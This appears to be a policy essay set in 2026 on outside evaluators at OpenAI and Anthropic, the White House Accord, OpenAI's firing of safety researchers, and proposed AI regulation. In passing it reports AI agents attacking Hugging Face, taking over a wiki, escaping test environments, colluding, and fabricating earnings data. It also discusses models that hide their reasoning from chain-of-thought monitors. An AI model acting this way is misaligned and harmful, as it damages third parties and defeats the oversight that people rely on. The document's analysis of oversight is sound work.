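Anthropic offers METR broader access than OpenAI offers its assessors. A METR employee who finds something odd at Anthropic can investigate it much as a member of Anthropic's own risk team could, while OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can request more access during their six weeks, which start in early December, and OpenAI decides each request. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

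A company without a veto over an evaluator's report can still limit what readers learn from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its broad conclusions freely and tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Anthropic said it was removing details that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a fair concern in a report about speeding up AI research. By comparison, readers lost little from OpenAI's redactions in August.

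Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about it. The model that mainly drove the summer's Hugging Face attack was also internal-only. If Transluce found the same tendencies in that model's successor, its public report would omit them. The board's Safety and Security Committee would still see them because it receives the full report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

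OpenAI also limits what evaluators may publish from conversations with its employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's description of the rule. Apollo cannot publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it (presumably by confirming it in writing) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

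The rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be wrong or repeating gossip, and a public report should not present either as fact. It also keeps a careless remark to an evaluator from being published soon afterward. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a statement, the company learns that one of its employees made it, and in a small team it may be easy to guess who. The rule as Apollo describes it does not prevent OpenAI from punishing that person. After the October firings, an employee might well prefer to say nothing. An agreement could reduce the problem by forbidding the company to try to identify the speaker, or by letting the evaluator look for supporting records before asking the company.

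Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole approach because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent. Both kinds of outsider are given desks and laptops, but Gyges is right that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor. METR's own remarks on its incentives also support part of the criticism. Yet evaluators without formal power can find things a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that during a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March, METR identified a flaw that the company fixed within a day.

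### Did OpenAI narrow METR's access?

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firing to end its work with METR or narrow evaluators' access. OpenAI has not ended the work. On 22 October, three weeks after the firings, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, a critical report based on three weeks of work with deep access. The report examined systems as they stood in July, so OpenAI may have granted the access before the firings. After the report came out, OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors and made a preliminary agreement for another assessment of its monitoring.

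Outside evaluators have more access to OpenAI than they did in August, though a different starting point could lead to a different conclusion. In August METR had six days and a set of records about one incident. Under the November agreement it can sample checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research, which did not take part in August, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

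Outside evaluators have much less access than they expected after Altman's promise of 12 September, when he spoke of employee-level access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing it at all and thinks well of the four organisations, but he reads the announcement as a retreat. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which includes a pledge on outside evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

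There is little evidence that the firings caused the shortfall. OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September, more than a week before the firings became public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included time to fix problems before findings were published. So while Korbak still worked there, OpenAI was planning to choose what assessors examined and influence when they published. The rule on conversations with employees is more likely to have been a reaction to the dispute, but a cautious lawyer might have written it anyway.

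The published terms cannot show which explanation is right, because they contain only the final agreement. They do not include what METR asked for, what OpenAI offered it in September, or whether anyone changed the offer after 1 October. They also cannot show how employees behave around an evaluator. An evaluator may have permission to interview a whole team and still hear only what its members think is safe to say.

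Transluce has committed to publishing what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If METR published a similar list going back to September, readers could see whether OpenAI withdrew any access after firing METR's contact.

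## The case against relying on AI companies to police themselves

When OpenAI named its four outside assessors in November, it presented the programme as a way of keeping a promise it had made at the White House. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives from six companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for any AI.) In *Fortune*, Turner, Scorah and Koch argue against the policy behind this agreement, using the firings as their main evidence that the policy is dangerous.

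### What the companies promised

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

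1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
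4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalty of its own, and Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. A company that promised to hire an auditor and never did would not break any law by that alone. However, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so falsely advertising an independent audit would be risky. California could also penalise OpenAI under SB 53 if the company wrote the Accord's four layers into its published safety framework and then ignored them, but OpenAI does not have to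 include them.

Large banks have similar layers. Some employees run the controls, others check them, outside auditors test the results, and a committee of directors hears from all of them. But the law requires a bank to have these audits, and a supervisor can punish it for serious failures. The Accord has no supervisor, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or send them to the government.

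The White House added deadlines on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until common standards exist, an auditor can test whether a company's controls work as the company says, but will find it harder to judge whether they are good enough.

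OpenAI may think its four assessors already meet the December deadline. METR plans to assess the company's monitoring, which is clearly a control in the Accord's sense. Goodfire's study of faults inside models fits that meaning less well.

The Accord is at least public. In early August, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported on secret safety measures that the administration was working on with AI companies, and on lawmakers who attacked its strategy as "ad-hoc". A month later, advocacy groups wrote to Trump about another voluntary arrangement, a framework for government reviews of advanced models that supports his executive order of 2 June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they objected to giving the government priority access to models through a confidential process, and said that the framework "must be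 public". (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that Carson runs.)

### The authors of the op-ed

Alex Turner was a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and the article's claim to experience inside a leading AI lab seems to rest on his time there. He resigned after Google signed an AI deal with the Pentagon. According to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, he thought the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, and around 600 Google employees had reportedly opposed it. Turner's July 2026 essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes how he tried to stop the deal from the inside. He writes that senior managers insisted Google would not give way, and then it quietly signed. He concludes that powerful people and institutions "failed to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure", so he was already sceptical of such promises before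 the OpenAI firings. Google also signed the Accord, which makes his experience relevant, although his dispute was about military contracts and not safety incidents.

Amber Scorah is a co-founder of Back Channel, an alliance for AI accountability. She previously co-founded Psst.org, a secure platform for whistleblowers in AI and technology, and Lioness, which publishes insiders' stories about large companies, according to her Tech Policy Press contributor page, *Amber Scorah*.

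Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises employees and educates policymakers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Karl Koch*. AIWI says its host organisation is Whistleblower Netzwerk, one of the oldest whistleblower support groups in the world.

None of the three has an obvious financial interest in OpenAI's failure. But Scorah and Koch have built organisations for employees who do not trust their employers' internal channels, and a widely reported dismissal probably brings such organisations attention and donors. They would lose contacts, though, if employees became too frightened to talk to anyone. Through their work they also learn of cases that never reach the press, but they can seldom cite these without exposing somebody.

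### The argument

Turner, Scorah and Koch do not number their steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Under a voluntary regime, an AI company shares only what it wants and hides the rest.
2. OpenAI promised to be open with outside evaluators. Altman called employee-like access for them "a great idea" on 12 September, and Brockman signed the Accord on 29 September.
3. OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, reportedly for sharing information with evaluators.
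4. It had already been slow to disclose several incidents, and its actions often contradict its words.
5. The public therefore should not rely on OpenAI's promises, or on a federal policy made up of such promises.

They sum up OpenAI's conduct as "strong self-policing—of its own safety staff, but not of its own behavior". They also mention that members of Congress said it was "refusing to tell" them about other incidents.

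One of their examples is weaker than it looks. They write that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced a breach. This is true, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) dates OpenAI's disclosure to 21 July. But if OpenAI learned of the attack only on 19 July, as it says, it disclosed its part quickly, in two days. The German wiki is a much better example of a company keeping quiet.

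### Approved and unapproved sharing

The op-ed mainly contrasts OpenAI's promise to share information with evaluators and its firing of people who shared it. These conflict only if the promise covered what the employees shared. A hospital can let inspectors read patient files and still fire a nurse who texts those files to an inspector's private phone. OpenAI could likewise welcome METR's scrutiny and still punish employees for sharing information without its approval.

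Altman's promise also concerned future embedded assessors, and OpenAI had not yet agreed terms with any. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face incident two weeks earlier, so whatever Korbak sent during that investigation fell under OpenAI's older and apparently unfinished rules.

The op-ed emphasises the two days between the Accord and the firings, but 1 October is when the *Wall Street Journal* reported the firings, and OpenAI could have decided on them earlier. The company says it investigated thoroughly first. If so, the investigation was probably under way when Brockman signed, and the firings are unlikely to have been a sudden change of mind about the Accord. That would also reflect badly on OpenAI, because it would have promised the White House independent evaluation while investigating its own employees for their contact with safety organisations.

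Korbak fits the contrast best of the three researchers. OpenAI would have contradicted itself if it assigned him to deal with METR and then fired him for how he did it, without telling him what he had done wrong.

### If OpenAI's account is true

If all three researchers broke clear rules more than once, and OpenAI would have treated anyone else the same way, the accusation of hypocrisy fails and the firings are not evidence of whether OpenAI welcomes evaluators.

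Part of the argument against self-policing would stand even if OpenAI told the truth. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches, judged the evidence, chose the punishment and decided how much to tell the public. A company that had made up the whole case could have published the same statement that OpenAI did on 9 October, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether the firings were fair.

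Employers rarely publish their evidence against people they fire, even in heavily regulated industries. But a bank supervisor who suspected that a bank had fired someone for talking to its auditors could ask to see the evidence in private. The Accord gives nobody that role at OpenAI. A court or the California attorney general might obtain the evidence, but only if somebody sues or an investigation happens to cover it.

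Evidence from before the firings also supports the claim that companies choose what to share. In his follow-up letter on the Hugging Face attack, published by his office, Representative Casar objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing information to the public. On 9 September, Blumenthal wrote that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its failures. These complaints concern the terms on which OpenAI gave outsiders access, which METR's report describes in detail. They are better evidence for the op-ed's thesis than the dispute over the firings, because most of the facts in that dispute are secret.

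The thesis is slightly overstated, since victims and independent researchers exposed several of the year's incidents, but it holds for most of what happens on a company's own computers.

The fired researchers take a milder view than the op-ed does. Korbak and colleagues describe the summer's voluntary work with external auditors as "among our proudest achievements" and say it helped alert the world to what is happening in advanced AI. They ask OpenAI to keep its promises and don't ask Congress to replace those promises with law. This may only be because they were writing to OpenAI's safety committees rather than to legislators. Still, they think voluntary evaluation was worth having and fear losing it.

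### One company and six signatories

Five other companies also signed the Accord. Even if OpenAI behaved as badly as its critics say, whether its conduct counts against all the signatories depends on the op-ed's claim. One broken promise is enough to show that the Accord cannot guarantee good behaviour, but not that AI companies usually hide what they find.

According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed an incident during testing. Both companies share some embarrassing information even though no federal law requires it, but nobody can tell from these disclosures how much they left out. Anthropic has also given METR broader access than OpenAI has, under the same Accord and with the same lack of penalties. So companies can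 behave quite differently under a voluntary regime.

This variety is a weakness when one careless company can do serious damage. Suppose each of the six has a 90% chance of keeping a particular promise, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all six keep it is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so at least one would break it almost half the time even though each is fairly reliable. Developers outside the six have not promised anything. Among the six, the worst company's conduct matters more than the average, so the op-ed can fairly focus on one company as long as it does not present that company as typical.

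### The defence of voluntary commitments

Supporters of the Accord have mostly praised it without giving much of an argument. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes several of them. Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and admired the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The same day, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he thinks will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, signed but told reporters that the pact was only "a start".

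Huang came closest to giving a reason: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." If that is right, the public needs a way to see how safe the companies are, but the Accord does not require them to publish anything.

A stronger defence of self-policing would start with speed. The companies agreed to have auditors about three months after signing, which is much faster than Congress usually passes a law. Voluntary rules are also easier to change than laws, which matters because nobody yet knows the best way to control large groups of AI agents. A detailed statute written in June 2026 might have missed the problems that appeared in July. Voluntary access has already led to improvements, such as Anthropic's quick fix for the flaw that METR found in March.

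A company's commitment is hardest to rely on when keeping it would hurt the business. In their October letter, the House Democrats asked Altman to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight exists, Constantin reports. They had to ask because they had no power to require it. OpenAI may fully intend to keep the pause, but that could change if a competitor pulls ahead or investors become impatient, which is when the public most needs AI companies to keep their promises.

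A commentary in *Newsweek* attacked the idea of a morally binding pact more directly. It argued that AI is fundamentally unable to conceive of morality, and that morality is perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The point about AI is irrelevant because the Accord binds companies, not their models. The point about boardrooms is fairer, but the concern doesn't depend on cynicism about executives. Even well-meaning directors have to weigh safety against money, and under the Accord nobody outside the company can overrule them.

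### Whose interests the companies serve

*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a Brookings Institution article by Tom Wheeler, considers how to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest. Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, from 2013 to 2017. His concern goes beyond the op-ed's complaint about secrecy, because a company can be completely honest and still take risks the public would reject.

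The warnings at OpenAI in the months before the Hugging Face attack are a good example. According to Basu, the *New York Times* published its report about them on 29 September, the day of the Accord, while Altman was giving a speech at the company's developer conference. Employees had warned about poor monitoring, and the executives knew about the risk and accepted it, but much of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

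An external auditor who took the same warning to the same executives might have received the same answer. The Accord's board committee could help more, since it hears from the auditor directly and is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety. The boards of Google and Meta have no such restriction, and a risk worth taking for their shareholders may not be worth taking for everyone else.

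A regulator could tell a company to stop even when stopping would hurt the company. It could also make the wrong decision, by blocking a useful model or approving a dangerous one. Wheeler's concern is therefore a reason to give a body outside the industry a say, but it doesn't show how much power that body should have.

### What the alternatives would change

Scorah and Koch have both proposed remedies in other writing. In Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, the co-founders of Back Channel call for a coalition beyond the industry that includes workers and watchdogs. They point out that Anthropic brought companies together to deal with the cybersecurity dangers of its Mythos model. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend which disclosures and people to protect, which channels to provide, and what to require of the agencies that receive reports.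 Both approaches would help information get out of a company, but neither would by itself let anyone stop the company from using a dangerous model.

Three federal proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. Illinois has passed a law that requires independent audits, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first of its kind in any state.

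The table compares these measures with the Accord on two of the op-ed's objections: that companies choose what to share and that nothing happens when they break a promise.

| Measure | Who decides what outsiders can examine? | What can happen to the company? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Mostly the company, which hires its own auditor | No penalty under the Accord | Signed; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |
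| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator would have a role, through evaluations | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Bill |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A regulator, at least for what it needs to approve a model | The company could not release an advanced model without approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the company would have a large say | The government could block models or limit how fast capabilities grow; developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft; most measures would take 18 months to start |
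| Illinois SB 315 | State law requires an independent audit every year | A company that refuses an audit breaks the law | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |

The FRONTIER Act would only partly answer these objections. A company that ignored a warning could lose permission to use a model, which is far more serious than moral disapproval. But without binding standards, the regulator would have to argue in each case about what counts as dangerous, relying largely on evidence from the company.

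The MONITOR Act would give companies a strong reason to share information, because a developer would need the regulator's approval to sell a model. But the requirement applies at release, and even a strict release rule would probably not have covered the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The government's power to block dangerous models might have covered it, but only if officials had known about the danger.

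The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to addressing the op-ed's concerns. OpenAI could not dismiss a government evaluator the way it can decide not to renew METR's agreement. The draft's liability rules would also give companies a reason to prevent accidents that no evaluator notices. Hugging Face, for example, might have been able to claim damages without proving that OpenAI was careless, depending on how the final text defines liability. But if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until about July 2028.

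The draft might also indirectly protect employees in Korbak's position. A government evaluator working alongside them would probably count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, whereas METR does not. An employee could then report a violation or a catastrophic danger to that evaluator with much less risk.

Illinois's audits are the least dramatic of the alternatives, but they are the only one written into law. They would stop a large developer from abandoning independent audits whenever it liked. An annual audit is slow compared with an attack that lasted two and a half days, so it is mainly useful for finding weak controls before something goes wrong. Its value will depend heavily on how independent the auditors are. Companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, which gives those auditors a reason to avoid upsetting a valuable client. AI auditors chosen and paid the same way would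 have a similar reason to be lenient.

### Would a federal regulator be independent?

All three federal proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already has an office for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House's influence over CAISSI was growing, and its sources raised concerns about the office's independence. The story, carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), describes CAISSI as an independent division of the department whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

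Informal reporting does not necessarily mean that anyone is altering the centre's findings. Presidents normally expect to know what federal agencies are doing, and the White House has a legitimate reason to ask for updates because it has just announced deadlines for AI companies. But it has also said publicly that the companies should police themselves, so officials may hesitate to tell it that one of the six signatories is failing, particularly if their reports leave no formal record.

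The op-ed's complaint about companies could then apply to the government too, because a regulator that works in private can share what suits it and withhold the rest. The confidential framework that ARI's coalition objected to shows that this is possible, since it gave the government access to advanced models under rules the public could not see.

Congress could reduce the danger by requiring the regulator to publish its decisions and reasons, with narrow exceptions for security, and to send its full findings to committees led by both parties. It could also protect the regulator's staff who report political pressure. The states would provide a further check because none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. If a federal regulator were lenient with OpenAI, the company would still have to satisfy California's attorney general and, from 2028, an auditor under Illinois law.

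## OpenAI's credibility problem

OpenAI holds most of the evidence about the firings and has released none of it, so readers have to decide how far to trust its word. The obvious way to judge is by how reliable its word has been in the past. Other publications besides *Understanding AI* have discussed the charge that OpenAI has lost its credibility, and other critics have pointed to particular cases.

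Their cases tend to mix honesty with reliability. A company that drops an announced plan is unreliable but may have meant what it said, whereas one that misdescribes what it has already done is dishonest. OpenAI's statement about the firings describes a past action, so a record of false accounts would be better evidence of whether to believe it than a record of dropped plans.

### Altman on employee-like access

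Turner, Scorah and Koch open their article by noting that on 12 September Altman praised the idea of giving evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI told NPR in October that it had not abandoned its safety commitment, but the terms it published in November fall well short of what Altman had praised.

Still, Altman called the idea great but did not promise it by a date, and nothing suggests that he was insincere. Ten days later OpenAI published narrower principles, probably because other people in the company scaled back the idea as they worked out the details. It makes sense to discount what he says about future access until written terms appear, but this episode is only a slight reason to doubt OpenAI's account of the three dismissals.

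### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability". Turner, Scorah and Koch write that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's own document describes as harder to monitor.

Monitoring a chain of thought works only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. Greenblatt tested this on Astra and reported, in a post reproduced in *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026), that it seemed to solve hard competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning. Earlier models could manage only basic word problems that way. A model that can solve hard problems without written reasoning might also plan something harmful that way, and a program that reads its text would find nothing wrong. Marcus adds that OpenAI's own data showed some loss of monitorability, particularly for "destructive actions", citing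 a post by Korbak, who still worked at OpenAI at the time.

On 6 September, with Astra already out, Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind". According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), he conceded that this kind of monitoring was becoming steadily less reliable, partly because a model's reasoning now blends with conversation that OpenAI has to supervise, and partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

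The same day, OpenAI published a post saying that its agents now do 3.1 days of work for every day a person does. The AI Downside describes the post as a boast and contrasts it with the plea for a slowdown. The two are compatible, though, because people can check a smaller share of agents' work as the agents get faster, which makes a slowdown more useful.

In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI said that the whole industry, itself included, has to commit to monitorability. This position has some merit, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that does not, so it can sincerely want a shared limit while it keeps racing. But Astra gave every competitor a reason to follow, and within a month OpenAI had fired Balesni, who was trying to negotiate the shared limit.

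Turner, Scorah and Koch give a better example of OpenAI neglecting its own advice. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought, yet OpenAI failed to monitor the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The op-ed says this happened even after the company had caught agents breaking out of confinement to collude. Competition explains this failure less well than it explains Astra, because OpenAI could have read what its agents were writing without making its products worse, although the extra checks would have taken some computing power and perhaps some time.

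The release of Astra counts slightly in favour of OpenAI's honesty. OpenAI published the evidence that allowed critics to say the model was harder to monitor, and one of its employees was able to discuss that evidence on X.

### The Midas Project's complaint

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. This charge is easier to check than the others because it is based on comparing public documents.

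OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, and SB 53 obliges the company to follow it. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, an article written with Nolan, explains, the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four categories of risk:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
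- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The company is to give the model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI has since released a preview of GPT-5.6 (June), GPT-5.6 (July), and Astra. The safety documents published with these models, called system cards, give no tiers and have no section on any of the four categories.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said that an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document describes how its practices fit particular regulations. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older policy. Astra got the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical", which means it can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself.

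This reply may be good enough for cyber offence, where OpenAI did publish an assessment under another name. It is much weaker for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated in July. The Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk at all. OpenAI could argue that its monitorability tests partly assess this risk, or that it assigned tiers privately. But the safeguards depend on the tier, so if the tiers are private, outsiders cannot tell which safeguards OpenAI has promised.

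The financial risk to OpenAI is small. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, three violations would cost $3 million. If a court counted every missing tier separately, four categories in each of three releases would make 12 violations, or $12 million. An official finding that OpenAI broke the rule would probably hurt the company more than the fine, because it wrote the rule itself. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune*.

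The complaint is also in tension with the firings. OpenAI wants a flexible reading of a policy that binds the company, but it fired three employees under policies it calls clear.

### Red lines and the Preparedness team

Turner, Scorah and Koch also accuse OpenAI of claiming "red lines" that it did not hold. A red line is a limit that a company says it will never cross. Such a promise is useful if it names the forbidden act and outsiders can see whether the act took place. Otherwise the company decides afterwards whether it crossed the line.

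A dispute from August bears more directly on how to read OpenAI's denials. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson replied in a statement that TNW added to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to the head of safety. The *Financial Times* had reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The two descriptions are very close, as TNW points out, and OpenAI mainly disputed the word "disbanded".

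*OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review of the company's first year under its agreement with California's attorney general, still lists the team as the fourth safety team that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

OpenAI's denial about the firings is similarly narrow, since it does not rule out that the company fired Korbak for how he dealt with METR. Both statements could still be true, but a reader should check exactly what OpenAI is denying and what it has not addressed.

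### Gary Marcus's case for a pause

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, takes distrust of OpenAI further than the op-ed does. He published *Pause OpenAI, now* on 4 September, four weeks before news of the firings, so his view of the company does not depend on them. His conclusion is that OpenAI "simply cannot be trusted", and he gives four reasons:

1. Altman is untrustworthy, as Marcus has argued for years and as a long *New Yorker* article in April seemed to him to confirm.
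2. OpenAI released Astra although its own data showed that the model was harder to monitor, which Marcus regards as trading safety for a modest gain in performance.
3. Joshua Achiam, who had recently left OpenAI, published an essay that Marcus reads as asking the public to accept that rogue AI is here to stay.
4. OpenAI knew for weeks that its agents had taken over the German wiki and apparently tried to keep this quiet.

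Marcus concedes that the Hugging Face attack was "not quite as bad as it seemed", because it happened during a test in which OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. He also thinks ordinary cybersecurity could probably have prevented it, and he doubts that Astra is artificial general intelligence. He fears OpenAI's poor judgement rather than an imminent superhuman machine.

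The fourth reason is the best because it concerns something OpenAI had done but did not report, and it prompted Marcus to write. The third is poor evidence. Achiam no longer worked at OpenAI, and Marcus only presumes that he still owned stock, so the essay shows only what Achiam thinks. Marcus calls him one of the company's "proxies" but does not demonstrate that connection.

Marcus suggests putting OpenAI into receivership, in which an outsider runs a company, usually one close to bankruptcy, until it has fixed its main problems. Receivers mostly protect creditors, though, and few would know how to supervise the training of an AI model. The injunction California asked for in November is closer to what courts ordinarily do. Marcus would not trust OpenAI until it replaced both Altman and Brockman, and he wants Congress to investigate whether to sanction or pause the company. Pausing OpenAI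 alone would leave its competitors free to carry on, and Marcus agrees that the problem is wider than one company. Brockman had said that the White House vetted and approved Astra. Marcus infers from this that officials were not looking at monitorability, though he admits he does not know what they look at.

He put the chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within 12 months at "certainly over 50%". He did not define "major", so people may disagree in September 2027 about whether he was right.

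On 8 September, Marcus added to the charge in *OpenAI's Egregious Pattern of Misconduct* (Marcus, 2026), which counts nine troubling reports in seven days. They range from hacks to what he calls possible data fudging and "maybe even" intellectual theft. He hedged several of them, so the count is less informative than a few confirmed reports would be.

### Evidence in OpenAI's favour

OpenAI has often published damaging information about itself without a legal duty to do so. In *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (Newton, 2026), Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, pointed out that nothing had required OpenAI to release so much detail in the report on the attack, and called its decision to let in outside researchers another voluntary step. Newton discloses at the top of each column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but any bias this causes should not be towards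 OpenAI.

Some critics think OpenAI's confessions do it very little harm, which removes the usual reason to believe a confession more than a reassurance. John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist quoted by Wilkins, traces the pattern back to February 2019, when OpenAI said that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release. Microsoft later invested $1 billion in the company. On this view, investors take a warning that a model is dangerous as a sign that it is powerful.

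That explanation suits a daring break-in better than it suits most of what OpenAI disclosed in the autumn. Disclosing that a model made up earnings data because it could not find the real figures does not advertise anything. Newton accepts that AI companies are poor messengers about risk. In *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026), he lists marketing, shifting blame and shaping regulation to suit themselves as motives people can reasonably suspect, but he still thinks the public should take their warnings seriously.

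Marcus and Thickstun both distrust OpenAI, Marcus for hiding danger and Thickstun for using it as marketing. The company risks disbelief however it describes an incident, because some people dismiss a serious rating as marketing and others see a minor one as a cover-up.

More disclosure might repair OpenAI's credibility over time, but how the company discloses matters too. The day after OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September, Goswami (2026), in *OpenAI will tell us when the world is ending*, wrote that transparency "goes a long way with investors and the public". On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified "dozens of third parties" that its models might have got past their security controls, disrupted their services or otherwise affected their sites. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, called this about the closest thing yet to an honest account. He also objected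 that OpenAI wrote of "interactions" where he saw attacks, said that most cases were less severe without describing the rest, and gave no total. Within about a week the number of organisations OpenAI had alerted passed 100. The company may have found more cases as its review went on, but without a running total outsiders could not tell new discoveries from old ones it was releasing slowly.

The appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, is harder to dismiss as public relations. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, on 9 September. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that OpenAI had little choice. Its agreement with California's attorney general required it to add a foundation director who does not also sit on the company's board, and it appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over safety.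 Only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Christiano and Zico Kolter, are not also on the company's board. The other nine owe duties both to the charity's mission and to a business with investors.

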